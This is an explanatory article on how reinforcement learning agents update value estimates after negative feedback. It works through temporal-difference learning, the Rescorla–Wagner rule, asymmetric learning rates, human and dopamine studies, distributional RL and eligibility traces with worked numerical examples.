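# How reinforcement learning agents revise learned values after negative feedback

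## What is a learned value, and what counts as negative feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent receives a numerical score for the result of each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score, without being shown the right answer. Most agents also keep running estimates of how good different situations and actions are, use those estimates to choose what to do, and correct them when events turn out better or worse than predicted. According to the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), animal learning inspired many of the core algorithms, and the algorithms have since given psychologists better models of some of their data.

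### Reward, return, value and policy

At each time step, the agent is in a state, meaning its situation as far as it can detect it, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal version, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a rule that assigns rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

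The running example is a rat in a chamber that hears a tone. If it then goes to the food tray, it finds a pellet, and if it stays put, nothing happens. Eating the pellet gives a reward of +1, and every other event gives 0. Later, the pellets start to make the rat ill some hours after it eats them, and the illness gives a reward of −2.

The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

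G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, forty steps of delay reduce a penalty of −2 to about −0.03. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) offers three interpretations of γ. The agent may value later rewards less. The task may have a chance of 1 − γ of ending or changing at every step, so later rewards might never come. Or γ may be a technical device for making the estimates less noisy, which fits best with researchers usually scoring trained agents without discounting.

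An agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's estimate of the return that follows it under that policy. For a well-trained rat that always goes to the tray, with γ = 0.9, the pellet has a value of 1 and the tone has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although the tone itself has never brought any reward. An agent can also store a value for each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and compare those values directly.

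Reward is the feedback an agent receives, value is the future reward it predicts, and policy is how it chooses actions. Reward and value can differ considerably. Sutton and Barto describe a grid on which an agent moves at random. Hitting the edge gives a reward of −1, leaving square A gives +10, and leaving square B gives +5. The value of A is only 8.8 because leaving it puts the agent where it will probably hit the edge. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because leaving it puts the agent on a square with positive value. Values also depend on the policy. In a similar grid of Jensen's, with a cliff (−100) and a goal (+50), the squares beside the cliff have low values for an agent that moves at random, since it often falls off, and high values for one that follows the best route.

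Designers write the reward. They don't normally write the values or the policy, which the agent has to learn. And a value-based agent chooses by value: *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives this as the reason why so many algorithms centre on estimating values accurately. A reward that has already arrived can therefore affect later choices only by changing something the agent has stored. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* has a vivid picture of this, in which an agent has "10 points of desire" for some scenario, the scenario happens, and the reward is −5. A separate and rather simple-minded process then edits the desire to shrink the gap. (Some methods skip values and adjust the policy straight from the rewards.)

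### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The idea that learning depends on a failed prediction developed through research on classical conditioning, the kind of learning that made Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivate at the sound of a metronome that regularly preceded food. In one widely used experiment, a rabbit hears a tone and then feels a puff of air at its eye, until the tone alone makes it close its inner eyelid. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and keeps giving the puff. The rabbit hardly responds to the light alone, even though the light and puff have occurred together many times. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when events surprise them. On their account, the rabbit learned little about the light because the tone already predicted the puff.

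Suppose that cues A and X appear together on a trial and outcome Y follows. In Sutton and Barto's notation, the rule for A is:

ΔV_A = α_A β_Y (R_Y − V_AX), where V_AX = V_A + V_X

V_A is the associative strength of A, a number for how strongly A predicts the outcome, and ΔV_A is the change in it. The product α_A β_Y is the learning rate, which may differ between cues and between outcomes. R_Y is the strength that the outcome can support, in effect the size of the outcome. V_AX is the combined prediction from everything present. The strength of X changes by the same rule, with its own learning rate. With a single cue, the rule reduces to V ← V + α(R − V), where the arrow means "replace the old value with".

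Suppose a tone and a light are trained separately until each predicts one pellet. If they are then presented together with one pellet, the combined prediction is 2, the outcome is 1, and the error is −1. Both cues lose strength even though the amount of food has not changed.

### The temporal-difference error

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a whole trial as one event, ignoring the order and timing of what happens within it. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) argue in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* that this is also why the rule can't explain higher-order conditioning. In a case Pavlov reported, a dog had already learned to salivate to a metronome. His assistant then showed it a black square and started the metronome, without giving any food. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square. Food had never followed the square,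 so according to the Rescorla–Wagner rule the square should have gained no value.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning works from moment to moment instead. After each step it computes an error and corrects the value of the state that the agent has just left:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In these formulas, s is the state the agent just left, s′ ("s prime") is the state it just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current value estimates for the two states, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The TD error δ (delta) is the difference between what the agent predicted in s and the reward it received plus its discounted prediction from s′. The value of s changes by a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate α (alpha). If s′ ends the episode, its value is 0.

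If the metronome has a value of 1, then on its first pairing with the black square, r = 0, V(s′) = 1 and V(s) = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is +0.9, so the square gains value without any food. Similarly, arriving in a state of low value produces a negative error before any penalty has come.

### What bootstrapping adds

Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards another, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". The Monte Carlo method instead uses the actual return G, once it is known, to make the update V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)].

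The obvious advantage of TD learning is speed. Sutton and Barto imagine a driver who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later, the driver is stuck in a highway traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A TD learner starts raising the original estimate towards 50 minutes immediately, while a Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the driver gets home to correct it.

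Bootstrapping also changes which estimate a bad outcome counts against. In another of the textbook's examples, a learner sees eight short episodes. One goes from state A to state B and then ends, with no reward at either step. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo estimates A's value as 0, the only return that ever followed A. If TD replays the eight episodes until its estimates settle, it gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B were followed by a reward, so the lack of reward in A's only episode counts mostly as bad luck in B.

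If the process is Markov, TD's answer should predict new episodes better. But if A caused the failure through something that the description of B omits, bootstrapping keeps A's value from reflecting this. Mathematicians have proved that TD converges to the correct values for a fixed policy when each state's value is stored separately and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Sutton and Barto know of no proof that TD converges faster than Monte Carlo, though it usually has on tasks with random outcomes.

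### Negative compared with what?

For the purposes of learning, negative feedback is an outcome for which δ is below zero. This can happen even when the reward is positive. If an agent predicted +3 and receives +1 as its episode ends, then δ = 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate drops from 3 to 2.8. A negative reward can likewise produce a positive δ. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke counts as −1, but a lucky stroke from a spot valued at −3 to one valued at −1 gives δ = −1 − 1 + 3 = +1 (with no discounting).

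In a task that never ends, whether a reward is positive or negative doesn't matter by itself. Adding the same constant c to every reward raises every true value by c/(1 − γ), and the two changes cancel in the formula for δ. In a task that can end, adding a constant can change what the agent should do. An agent that receives −1 per step in a maze has a reason to get out, but adding 2 to every step's reward gives it a reason to stay.

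The psychologist B. F. Skinner's term "negative reinforcement" has a different meaning: an animal's action removes something unpleasant, and the animal then does it *more* often. Representing everything good and bad with one signed number is a workable simplification for machines, but a rougher one for brains. Subramanian and colleagues cite an experiment in which flashes of light taught songbirds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their choice of place.

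### Four kinds of bad news

People use "negative feedback" for at least four different events, and a TD learner handles each differently. In each case below, the rat starts fully trained, with the tone valued at 0.9 and the pellet at 1.

An expected reward may fail to appear. The tone sounds, the rat finds the tray empty, and the trial ends. The error is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the tone loses value. The pellet keeps its value because the rat never reached one. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* describes similar results from brain recordings, in which dopamine neurons fire more to unpredicted than to predicted rewards and fall quiet when a predicted reward doesn't come. That looks like a negative error without a penalty, though Jensen notes that researchers now dispute whether dopamine signals only reward errors. More empty trials lower the prediction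 further and, as *Updating dopamine reward signals* points out, make the next reward a bigger surprise.

A penalty can also produce a negative error. Suppose the rat gets its pellet together with an electric shock worth −2. The reward for that step is 1 − 2 = −1, and the error is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. This time the pellet's value falls first, and the tone's value falls on later trials. Once the pellet's value has fallen to −1, the same shock produces no error, so the outcome is no longer negative feedback, although it is still aversive.

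A penalty that arrives late is harder to learn from. The illness begins hours after the meal, when the rat is back in its home cage. The negative error arises there, so the one-step rule lowers the value of whatever state came just before the illness, not the value of the tone or the pellet. Working out which earlier states and actions should have their values changed is called the credit assignment problem. Subramanian and colleagues compare this to cooking a dish, tasting it only after finishing the recipe, and then having to work out which step went wrong.

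Finally, the worth of the outcome itself may change. Suppose the rat eats pellets in its home cage, where no tone sounds, then falls ill and avoids pellets from then on. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a modelling study of rats that work for food, represents such a change by switching the food's reward from +1 to −1. Because the tone has not sounded during this time, no error has occurred at the tone, and its stored value is still 0.9.

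Illness after food can be an example of either of these last two cases, which is probably why people confuse them. With a late penalty, the difficulty is connecting the illness with the meal. With a revaluation, the animal has already made that connection, and the question is whether the value of the tone changes too. Experimenters separate the two cases by not playing the tone while they make the animal ill.

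What happens at the next tone depends on how the agent arrives at its values. A model-free agent, such as the TD learner described so far, chooses from stored values and has to live through the new consequences before those values change. A model-based agent has learned what leads to what, and computes values from that knowledge when it needs them. (The successor representation, which a later section explains, lies between the two.)

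Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a maze that has two left-or-right choices and four goal boxes, worth 4, 0, 2 and 3. Someone puts a trained rat directly into the best box, where it finds that the reward has dropped from 4 to 1. A model-based rat can head for the box worth 3 on its very next run. A model-free rat goes back to the old box, perhaps many times, until the stored values along the route fall. Model-based planning takes more computation and makes mistakes when the model is wrong, so an agent may have good reason to use both methods. For the rat with the spoiled pellets, the model-based calculation at the next tone gives 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 for going to the tray and 0 for staying put, so it stays put. The stored value is still +0.9, so a rat that relies on it goes to the tray.

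## What does one bad outcome change in a temporal-difference learner?

In a table of stored values, a bad outcome moves one entry part of the way towards what has just happened. Take the rat whose pellet, valued at 1, now comes with an electric shock. As before, the net reward is −1 and the first error is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1:

V ← 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.8

The pellet has gone from good to bad, but its value is still 0.8. On the next trial the error is −1.8 and the value falls to 0.62. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trials:

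V = −1 + 2(0.9)ⁿ

This is 0.06 after six trials and −0.04 after seven. A rat that always picks the higher value, and that values leaving the pellet alone at 0, therefore eats seven shocked pellets before it refuses one. (It then stops collecting evidence, so the value stays at −0.04 and never reaches −1, a problem for a later section.)

Now suppose the pellet is a dummy, with no food and no shock. The value after n trials is (0.9)ⁿ, so it halves in about seven trials and never drops below zero. Omission can teach this learner that the pellet is worthless, but not that it is bad. It also gives the learner no reason to prefer staying put, unless going to the tray carries a penalty. If each trip carries a penalty of 0.1, the value approaches −0.1 and turns negative on the 23rd trip.

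The value of the tone that precedes the pellet changes later still. On the first shocked trial, the pellet is still valued at 1 when the rat goes to it from the tone, so there is no error at the tone. On the second trial, the pellet is worth 0.8, the error at the tone is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.18, and the tone's value falls from 0.9 to 0.88. If the rat keeps eating, the tone's value turns negative on the 17th trial, ten trials after the pellet's value does.

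| Trials | Pellet, with shock | Pellet, dummy | Tone, before shocked pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 14 | −0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 28 | −0.90 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

A higher learning rate would speed all this up, but it would also make the value depend more on the latest outcome. For a cue followed directly by its outcome, the rule is the same as V ← (1 − α)V + αr, a weighted average of the old value and the latest reward. Xia, Master and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* that a learning rate of 1 makes the value equal to whatever happened last. That works well if a shock comes every time. But if only one pellet in five carries a shock, the true mean is 0.6, and a learner with α = 1 rates pellets at −1 after every shock.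 With α = 0.1, the same shock takes the value from 0.6 to 0.44.

### When cues share parameters

Jensen notes that most natural environments have too many states for a table. Large agents instead compute their values with a neural network, on the assumption that similar states have similar values. A penalty in one state then changes parameters that the network also uses to compute the values of other states.

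Suppose a high tone and a low tone each predict a pellet, and each has a value of 1. The learner computes each value by adding two weights, one shared by all tones and one for that tone alone, and every weight starts at 0.5. Then a reward of −1 follows the high tone. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes every weight that contributed to the failed prediction. With a learning rate of 0.05 per weight, the shared weight and the high tone's own weight each fall by 0.1. The high tone's value drops to 0.8, as it would in a table. The low tone's value also drops, to 0.9, although nothing bad has ever followed that tone.

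If the low tone still brings food, its next trial produces a positive error that restores some of its lost value, and over many trials the two tones' values separate. If only the high tone sounds, the low tone's value doesn't recover, and it is at 0 by the time the high tone's value has reached −1. In a real network, the spread of a penalty depends on which states the network has learned to represent similarly, since nobody chooses what the states share.

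With shared weights, omitting a reward can also push a value below zero. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission* applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule to a standard procedure in which a tone alone brings food, but a tone and a light together bring nothing. On the first combined trial, the prediction is 1 and the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tone's value drops to 0.9 and the light's to −0.1. Food on the tone-only trials keeps restoring the tone's value, but nothing restores the light's, which falls towards −1 until the two predictions cancel. A table with a separate entry for "tone with light" would only lower that entry to 0.

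Bootstrapping also becomes less stable, because the network being trained also produces the target r + γV(s′). Jensen describes two remedies used in the 2013 deep Q-network. It computes targets with a copy of the network that stays fixed for several rounds of updates, and it trains on random samples from a buffer of past steps because consecutive steps are too similar. After an outcome changes, the buffer must slow revision, since it still contains steps from when the pellet was safe, and training on them pushes the value back up. Jensen's outline of the algorithm includes removing stale steps as an option.

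### The squares beside the cliff

Even in a tabular learner, a penalty can spread to neighbouring states through bootstrapping. In Jensen's cliff simulation, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and the goal (+50) is at the other end of the bottom row, with the cliff (−100) in between. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Early in training, the agent has learned that the cliff is bad but not yet where the goal is.

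How far the effect of a fall travels depends on what the agent assumes about its own next move. Jensen compares two rules for learning action values:

Q-learning: δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

SARSA: δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, while SARSA (state–action–reward–state–action) uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there. In the simulation, both agents pick a random action with probability 0.3 and otherwise take the action with the highest value.

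When a random move takes an agent over the edge of the cliff, both Q-learning and SARSA lower the value of that move from that square. Q-learning mostly leaves the values of earlier steps unchanged, because it updates them using the highest-valued next action, and a bad action doesn't affect that maximum as long as a better one is available. SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes. On some later visits that action is again the fall, and its low value reduces the value of the step that brought the agent to the edge. The Q-learning agent ends up taking the shortest route, right along the cliff, while the SARSA agent keeps a safe distance.

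With four possible moves, an agent on an edge square steps off on 0.3 ÷ 4 = 7.5% of its moves. A fall loses about 145 points compared with carrying on to the goal, so the agent loses about 11 points on average for each edge square, compared with 1 point for each extra step on a detour. As long as the random moves continue, SARSA's safer route earns a higher return. Once they stop, the Q-learner's route is better. Jensen notes that researchers often train Q-learners with random moves and then evaluate them without any. The two agents value the edge squares differently because they estimate returns for different policies.

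### Separate learning rates for good and bad surprises

So far, good and bad surprises of the same size have changed the learned value by equal amounts. A common variant uses one learning rate, α⁺, when the error is positive and another, α⁻, when it is negative. If an outcome is always the same, this changes only the speed of learning. With α⁻ = 0.05, the shocked pellet's value becomes negative on the 14th trial instead of the seventh, but it still approaches −1.

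If outcomes vary, the two rates also alter where the value comes to rest. Suppose that rewards of +1 and −1 are equally likely, with α⁺ = 0.2 and α⁻ = 0.05. The value stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

½ × 0.2 × (1 − V) = ½ × 0.05 × (V + 1)

The solution is V = 0.6. At that value, a reward of +1 raises the estimate by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and a reward of −1 lowers it by 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08, so the estimate hovers around 0.6 although the true mean reward is 0. More experience doesn't correct this bias. Swapping the two learning rates gives V = −0.6.

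Two different learning rates therefore give a learner an attitude towards risk. Offered this gamble or a certain 0, the first learner gambles and the second declines. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, cite an earlier experiment that found the same pattern in people. They let both rates evolve over 5,000 generations of simulated agents. The negative rate usually ended up higher when the safer option gave more reward, and the positive rate usually did when the riskier option gave more. Agents that faced four different tasks in a lifetime evolved a higher positive rate on average if at least one task rewarded risk. This makes sense if an agent that reacts strongly to one bad draw abandons the risky option before learning that it gives more reward.

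Optimism can also help when the best option keeps changing. In simulations of such reversal tasks, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* found that agents chose the better option more often the further α⁺ exceeded α⁻. The correlation was 0.90 when the two options paid out on 40% and 10% of trials, and 0.70 when they paid out on 80% and 20%. Part of the reason may be that optimism can exaggerate the difference between options. With rewards of 1 or 0 and the rates from the example above, the learned values of the 40% and 10% options settle at about 0.73 and 0.31, further apart than their true values. Those of the 80% and 20% options settle at 0.94 and 0.50, closer together than their true values, so the benefit there must have another cause.

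### Do people learn less from bad surprises?

Researchers infer a person's learning rates from choices because they can't observe the rates directly. They ask people to choose repeatedly between options, and write a model that turns stored values into choice probabilities. They then look for the learning rates that make each person's choices most probable.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, studied two groups of 20 adults, who chose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, both symbols paid out half the time. In others, one paid out on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In a third kind, the odds started at 83% and 17% and switched after 12 trials. The first group saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and their learning rate was higher for positive prediction errors than for negative ones (p = 0.03).

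The second group also saw what the other symbol would have paid. Good surprises again had more effect for the chosen symbol, but bad surprises had more effect for the rejected one. The bias therefore favoured outcomes that confirmed the choice, rather than good outcomes in general. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones fitted better than the alternatives, including a model in which people simply tended to repeat their last choice. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four further experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenters dictated the choice.

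Xia and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in a larger sample, with 264 people aged 8 to 30 in the final analysis. The participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and the right flower won on 80% of trials. Models in which losses had little or no effect explained their choices best. A learner can largely ignore losses in this task and still do well, since the right flower never changes and wins four times as often as the wrong one. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review by Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), concludes that the asymmetry generally appears across contexts and species.

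One objection concerns people's initial expectations. Most models set the initial value at 0 or at the midpoint of the possible outcomes. Suppose a person actually starts at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and learns at a rate of 0.4 from both wins and losses. A first win raises the value by 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33, and a first loss lowers it by 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07. A model that assumes a start of 0.5 calculates both errors as 0.5. To produce the same changes, it needs rates of about 0.66 for wins and 0.14 for losses, which makes equal learning rates look like strong optimism.

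Ni, Sun and Li (2023) tested this in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, with 27 people choosing between options with fixed odds and 29 choosing between options whose odds drifted. When they estimated each person's starting value along with the learning rates, the negative learning rate was higher than the positive one in every condition, whether people were playing for gains, for losses or, in the second experiment, for a mixture. The average estimated starting value in the first experiment's gain condition was 0.17. In simulations with known learning rates, fixing the starting value at 0.5 made learners who started lower look too optimistic and those who started higher look too pessimistic.

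This is a serious problem for the earlier results, including those of Xia and colleagues, who started every value at 0.5. But some of the estimated starting values are strange. In the drifting gain condition, people apparently started at 0.009, as if they expected to win almost nothing. Ni and colleagues point out that someone with a very low starting value gets a big positive surprise from the first win and then tends to stay with that option. A low estimate might therefore partly reflect a habit of sticking with options.

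The other main objection is that a person who stays with an option after a loss may just tend to repeat choices, rather than having learned little from the loss. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a version of the symbol task online, with 143 people in each feedback condition. A model without repetition reproduced the bias. They then gave each option a "choice trace", which rises every time the person picks the option and fades gradually otherwise. With this addition, the difference between the learning rates was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.59 when people saw only the chosen result). A trace that included only the most recent choice did not remove the difference, which may be why the 2017 comparison had seemed to rule out repetition. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed two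 older datasets with the gradual trace, the asymmetry remained in only one.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials. When the learning model included a tendency to repeat choices that builds up gradually, the estimated choice-confirmation bias was significantly smaller, but it remained overall and in most of the individual experiments.

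Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found a flaw in the combined model that both sides had relied on. They simulated people who repeat choices but learn equally from good and bad surprises, using repetition tendencies estimated from real participants. Fitting the combined model to the simulated choices still produced a learning bias in nearly all of the ten experiments they examined. This happened partly because the usual fitting method shrinks the estimate of repetition, and the remaining repetition appears as a difference between the learning rates. Too little data also contributed. Even with a better fitting method, the false bias took about 7,000 trials to disappear in one design, while these experiments usually have 200 to 400.

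Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested whether the bias in real data was larger than the false bias in simulated data. It was larger in five of the ten experiments, or in four when they divided the difference between the rates by their sum. Together, the ten experiments gave strong evidence that it was larger (p < 0.001), with a difference of around 0.1 between the two rates.

People probably have a modest bias towards outcomes that confirm their choices, at least in tasks like these. Accounting for repetition reduces the estimated bias but doesn't remove it. The objection about starting values is harder to dismiss, because it can reverse the direction of the result. The two-rate model may also be too simple. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used a language model to search for better equations and tested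 them on data from 386 people doing a task in which the best option changed every 15 trials. For people whose data were held out of the search, the equations fitted better than TD learning with two learning rates, even after a penalty for extra parameters.

### Dopamine and negative errors

In the mid-1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine neurons in macaques closely matched the TD error. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired in bursts after unexpected rewards and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. They also fired more at an unexpected cue for reward. Jensen adds that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons can drive learning, which suggests that the signal is a cause of learning and not just a by-product.

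Dopamine neurons also respond to penalties. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, an unexpected puff of air suppressed the firing of dopamine neurons, and a puff predicted by an odour suppressed it less. When the odour came without the puff, firing rose slightly. These responses fit a TD error in which the puff counts as a negative reward. The dips also move to earlier events during learning. According to the habenula review, dopamine release comes to fall at cues that predict the omission of a reward, much as it comes to rise at cues that predict a reward.

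But the negative half of the signal varies across brain regions. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found that dopamine axons in the dorsolateral striatum, an area Jensen links to model-free learning, largely lack the dip for worse-than-expected outcomes. The paper suggests that this may keep learned actions from being erased when they occasionally fail. In the two-rate model, the near-absence of a dip would correspond to an α⁻ close to zero.

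*Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes some dopamine neurons in rats that respond in the opposite direction to a TD error, firing more when an expected reward doesn't come and less when an unexpected one does. The increase occurred as the rats switched to pursuing the next reward. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, omitting a reward made animals lick less in anticipation on the following trials, as expected after a negative error, but the dopamine responses only partly matched prediction errors. The idea that every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same TD error is therefore too simple, although negative errors clearly appear in much of the system.

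### Many values for the same cue

Distributional reinforcement learning, which became popular in machine learning before neuroscience, learns the whole range of possible rewards and how likely each is, rather than only their average. A guaranteed reward of 0 and an even gamble between +1 and −1 have the same average, but an agent may benefit from treating them differently.

One way to do this is to give many units the same cue and different pairs of learning rates. With the gamble, each unit comes to rest at:

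V = (α⁺ − α⁻) / (α⁺ + α⁻)

For the gamble, a unit with rates of 0.2 and 0.05 settles at 0.6, a unit with equal rates at 0, and a unit with rates of 0.05 and 0.2 at −0.6. For the certain 0, all three settle at 0. The agent can therefore tell from the spread between the units that the gamble is risky. Because the optimistic and pessimistic units balance each other, the agent as a whole need not be biased.

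In such a population, the same outcome can be better than one unit's prediction and worse than another's. If the gamble unexpectedly paid 0, the error would be −0.6 for the optimistic unit and +0.6 for the pessimistic one. The units' values also change at different speeds. Suppose all three units start with a value of 1 for the shocked pellet. After seven shocks, the optimistic unit's value is still 0.40, while the pessimistic unit's has fallen to −0.58.

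*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence for this in dopamine neurons. Each neuron has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst, and this point varies between neurons. Neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones tend to have higher reversal points, as the theory predicts. Researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' combined activity.

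Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning and decisions. They used recordings from two macaques that chose between pictures with known chances of reward. Of 213 neurons, 41 carried prediction errors. Some of these were consistently optimistic and others pessimistic, and a neuron's optimism correlated with its relative response to good and bad surprises (r = 0.41).

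Those chances never changed, so the first dataset couldn't show how the neurons revise a value. Muller and colleagues therefore used a second task, in which each cue's value changed every five to nine trials. The model that best explained the neurons' activity gave each neuron separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. A pessimistic neuron lowered its prediction quickly after a disappointment and raised it slowly after a success, and an optimistic neuron did the reverse. The researchers found little evidence of this pattern in the other regions they recorded, possibly because fewer neurons there carried prediction errors.

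If the balance between such signals shifts, an animal's overall expectations might shift too. Biswas and Shabel (2026), in *Dopaminergic signatures of state and trait-like pessimism in mice*, recorded dopamine activity while mice responded to ambiguous cues. Mice that tended to interpret these cues pessimistically had larger dopamine responses when a reward did not come. When a mouse was pessimistic only on a single trial, the balance afterwards shifted towards reward, which would tend to correct the mood. Lasting pessimism had no such correction, and Biswas and Shabel suggest that the heavier weight on disappointments helps maintain it.

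## How does a late penalty reach the choice that caused it?

When the rat falls ill hours after eating, one-step TD lowers the value of whatever came just before the illness. If the rat falls ill after every meal, the value of the pellet eventually falls too. How many illnesses that takes depends on the learning method.

### Five states and one penalty

Suppose an agent passes through states 1 to 5 in order, and the episode then ends with a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0, every value starts at 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.1. The correct value of every state is −1.

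In the first episode, the one-step TD error is zero until the penalty arrives and lowers state 5's value to −0.1. In the second, the agent moves from state 4 to state 5, and state 4's value falls by a tenth of state 5's, to −0.01. State 3's value falls to −0.001 in the third episode, state 2's to −0.0001 in the fourth, and state 1's to −0.00001 in the fifth. State 5's value takes seven episodes to get halfway to −1, and state 1's takes 47.

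With the Monte Carlo method, all five values drop by 0.1 in the first episode, because each moves straight towards the full return.

Eligibility traces allow something in between. A trace is a number attached to each state that records how recently the agent was there. It rises by 1 on each visit and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Each error then changes every state's value in proportion to its trace:

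e(s) ← γλe(s), plus 1 if the agent is leaving s

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

With λ = 0.9, the traces of states 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656 when the penalty arrives. The error is −1, so state 1's value drops by about 0.066 in the first episode. With λ = 0, only the last state has a trace, and the method is one-step TD. With λ = 1, the traces don't fade in this example, and the first episode has the same effect as learning from the full return.

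| Change in the first episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| Trace, λ = 0.9 | −0.066 | −0.073 | −0.081 | −0.090 | −0.100 |
| Full return | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

### What the faster methods cost

Learning from the full return looks like the obvious choice on this chain, where nothing is random. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes λ as a setting that moves a learner between the high bias of one-step TD and the high variance of Monte Carlo.

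Bias here means that the target is wrong. In the first episode, one-step TD moves state 1's value towards state 2's estimated value, which is 0, when the true value is −1. The target stays wrong until state 2's estimate is corrected.

Variance comes from other random events along the way. Suppose each of the five steps also brings +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. The correct values are still −1, but a single return from state 1 now has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, more than twice the size of the penalty. With α fixed at 0.1, the Monte Carlo estimate for state 1 keeps fluctuating around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.51. For one-step TD, the figure is about 0.36, because it updates from the later states' values, where some of the coin tosses have already averaged out.

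With traces, blame also depends only on recency. If the rat falls ill two hours after the meal and each step lasts a minute, the pellet's trace at λ = 0.9 has shrunk to about three millionths, while the home cage's trace is at least 1.

One-step TD can never learn some tasks that a trace can. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between symbols C and D, neither of which gave an immediate reward. Choosing C earned a reward in a later trial, where the person chose between E and F and either choice led to the same outcome. That later trial looks the same whether the person chose C or D earlier, so a one-step learner that identifies trials by their symbols gives it a single value and passes that value back to both C and D. A trace from the earlier choice can connect C directly with the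 reward. People's responses to the task varied.

### Knowing about a penalty and accepting it anyway

An agent that keeps choosing something with a late penalty may not have learned about the penalty. Or it may have learned about it perfectly and given it little weight. Take an option that brings +1 now and −3 after d steps. With γ = 0.9, its value is:

1 − 3 × 0.9ᵈ

Suppose an option gives an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed penalty of 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the option is worth −0.05 if the penalty comes after 10 steps and +0.06 if it comes after 11. From 11 steps on, an agent with perfectly accurate values chooses it over an option worth 0. More training, an eligibility trace or a better credit assignment method won't change that choice. Only a different discount factor will. With γ = 0.99, the agent rejects the option until the delay reaches 110 steps.

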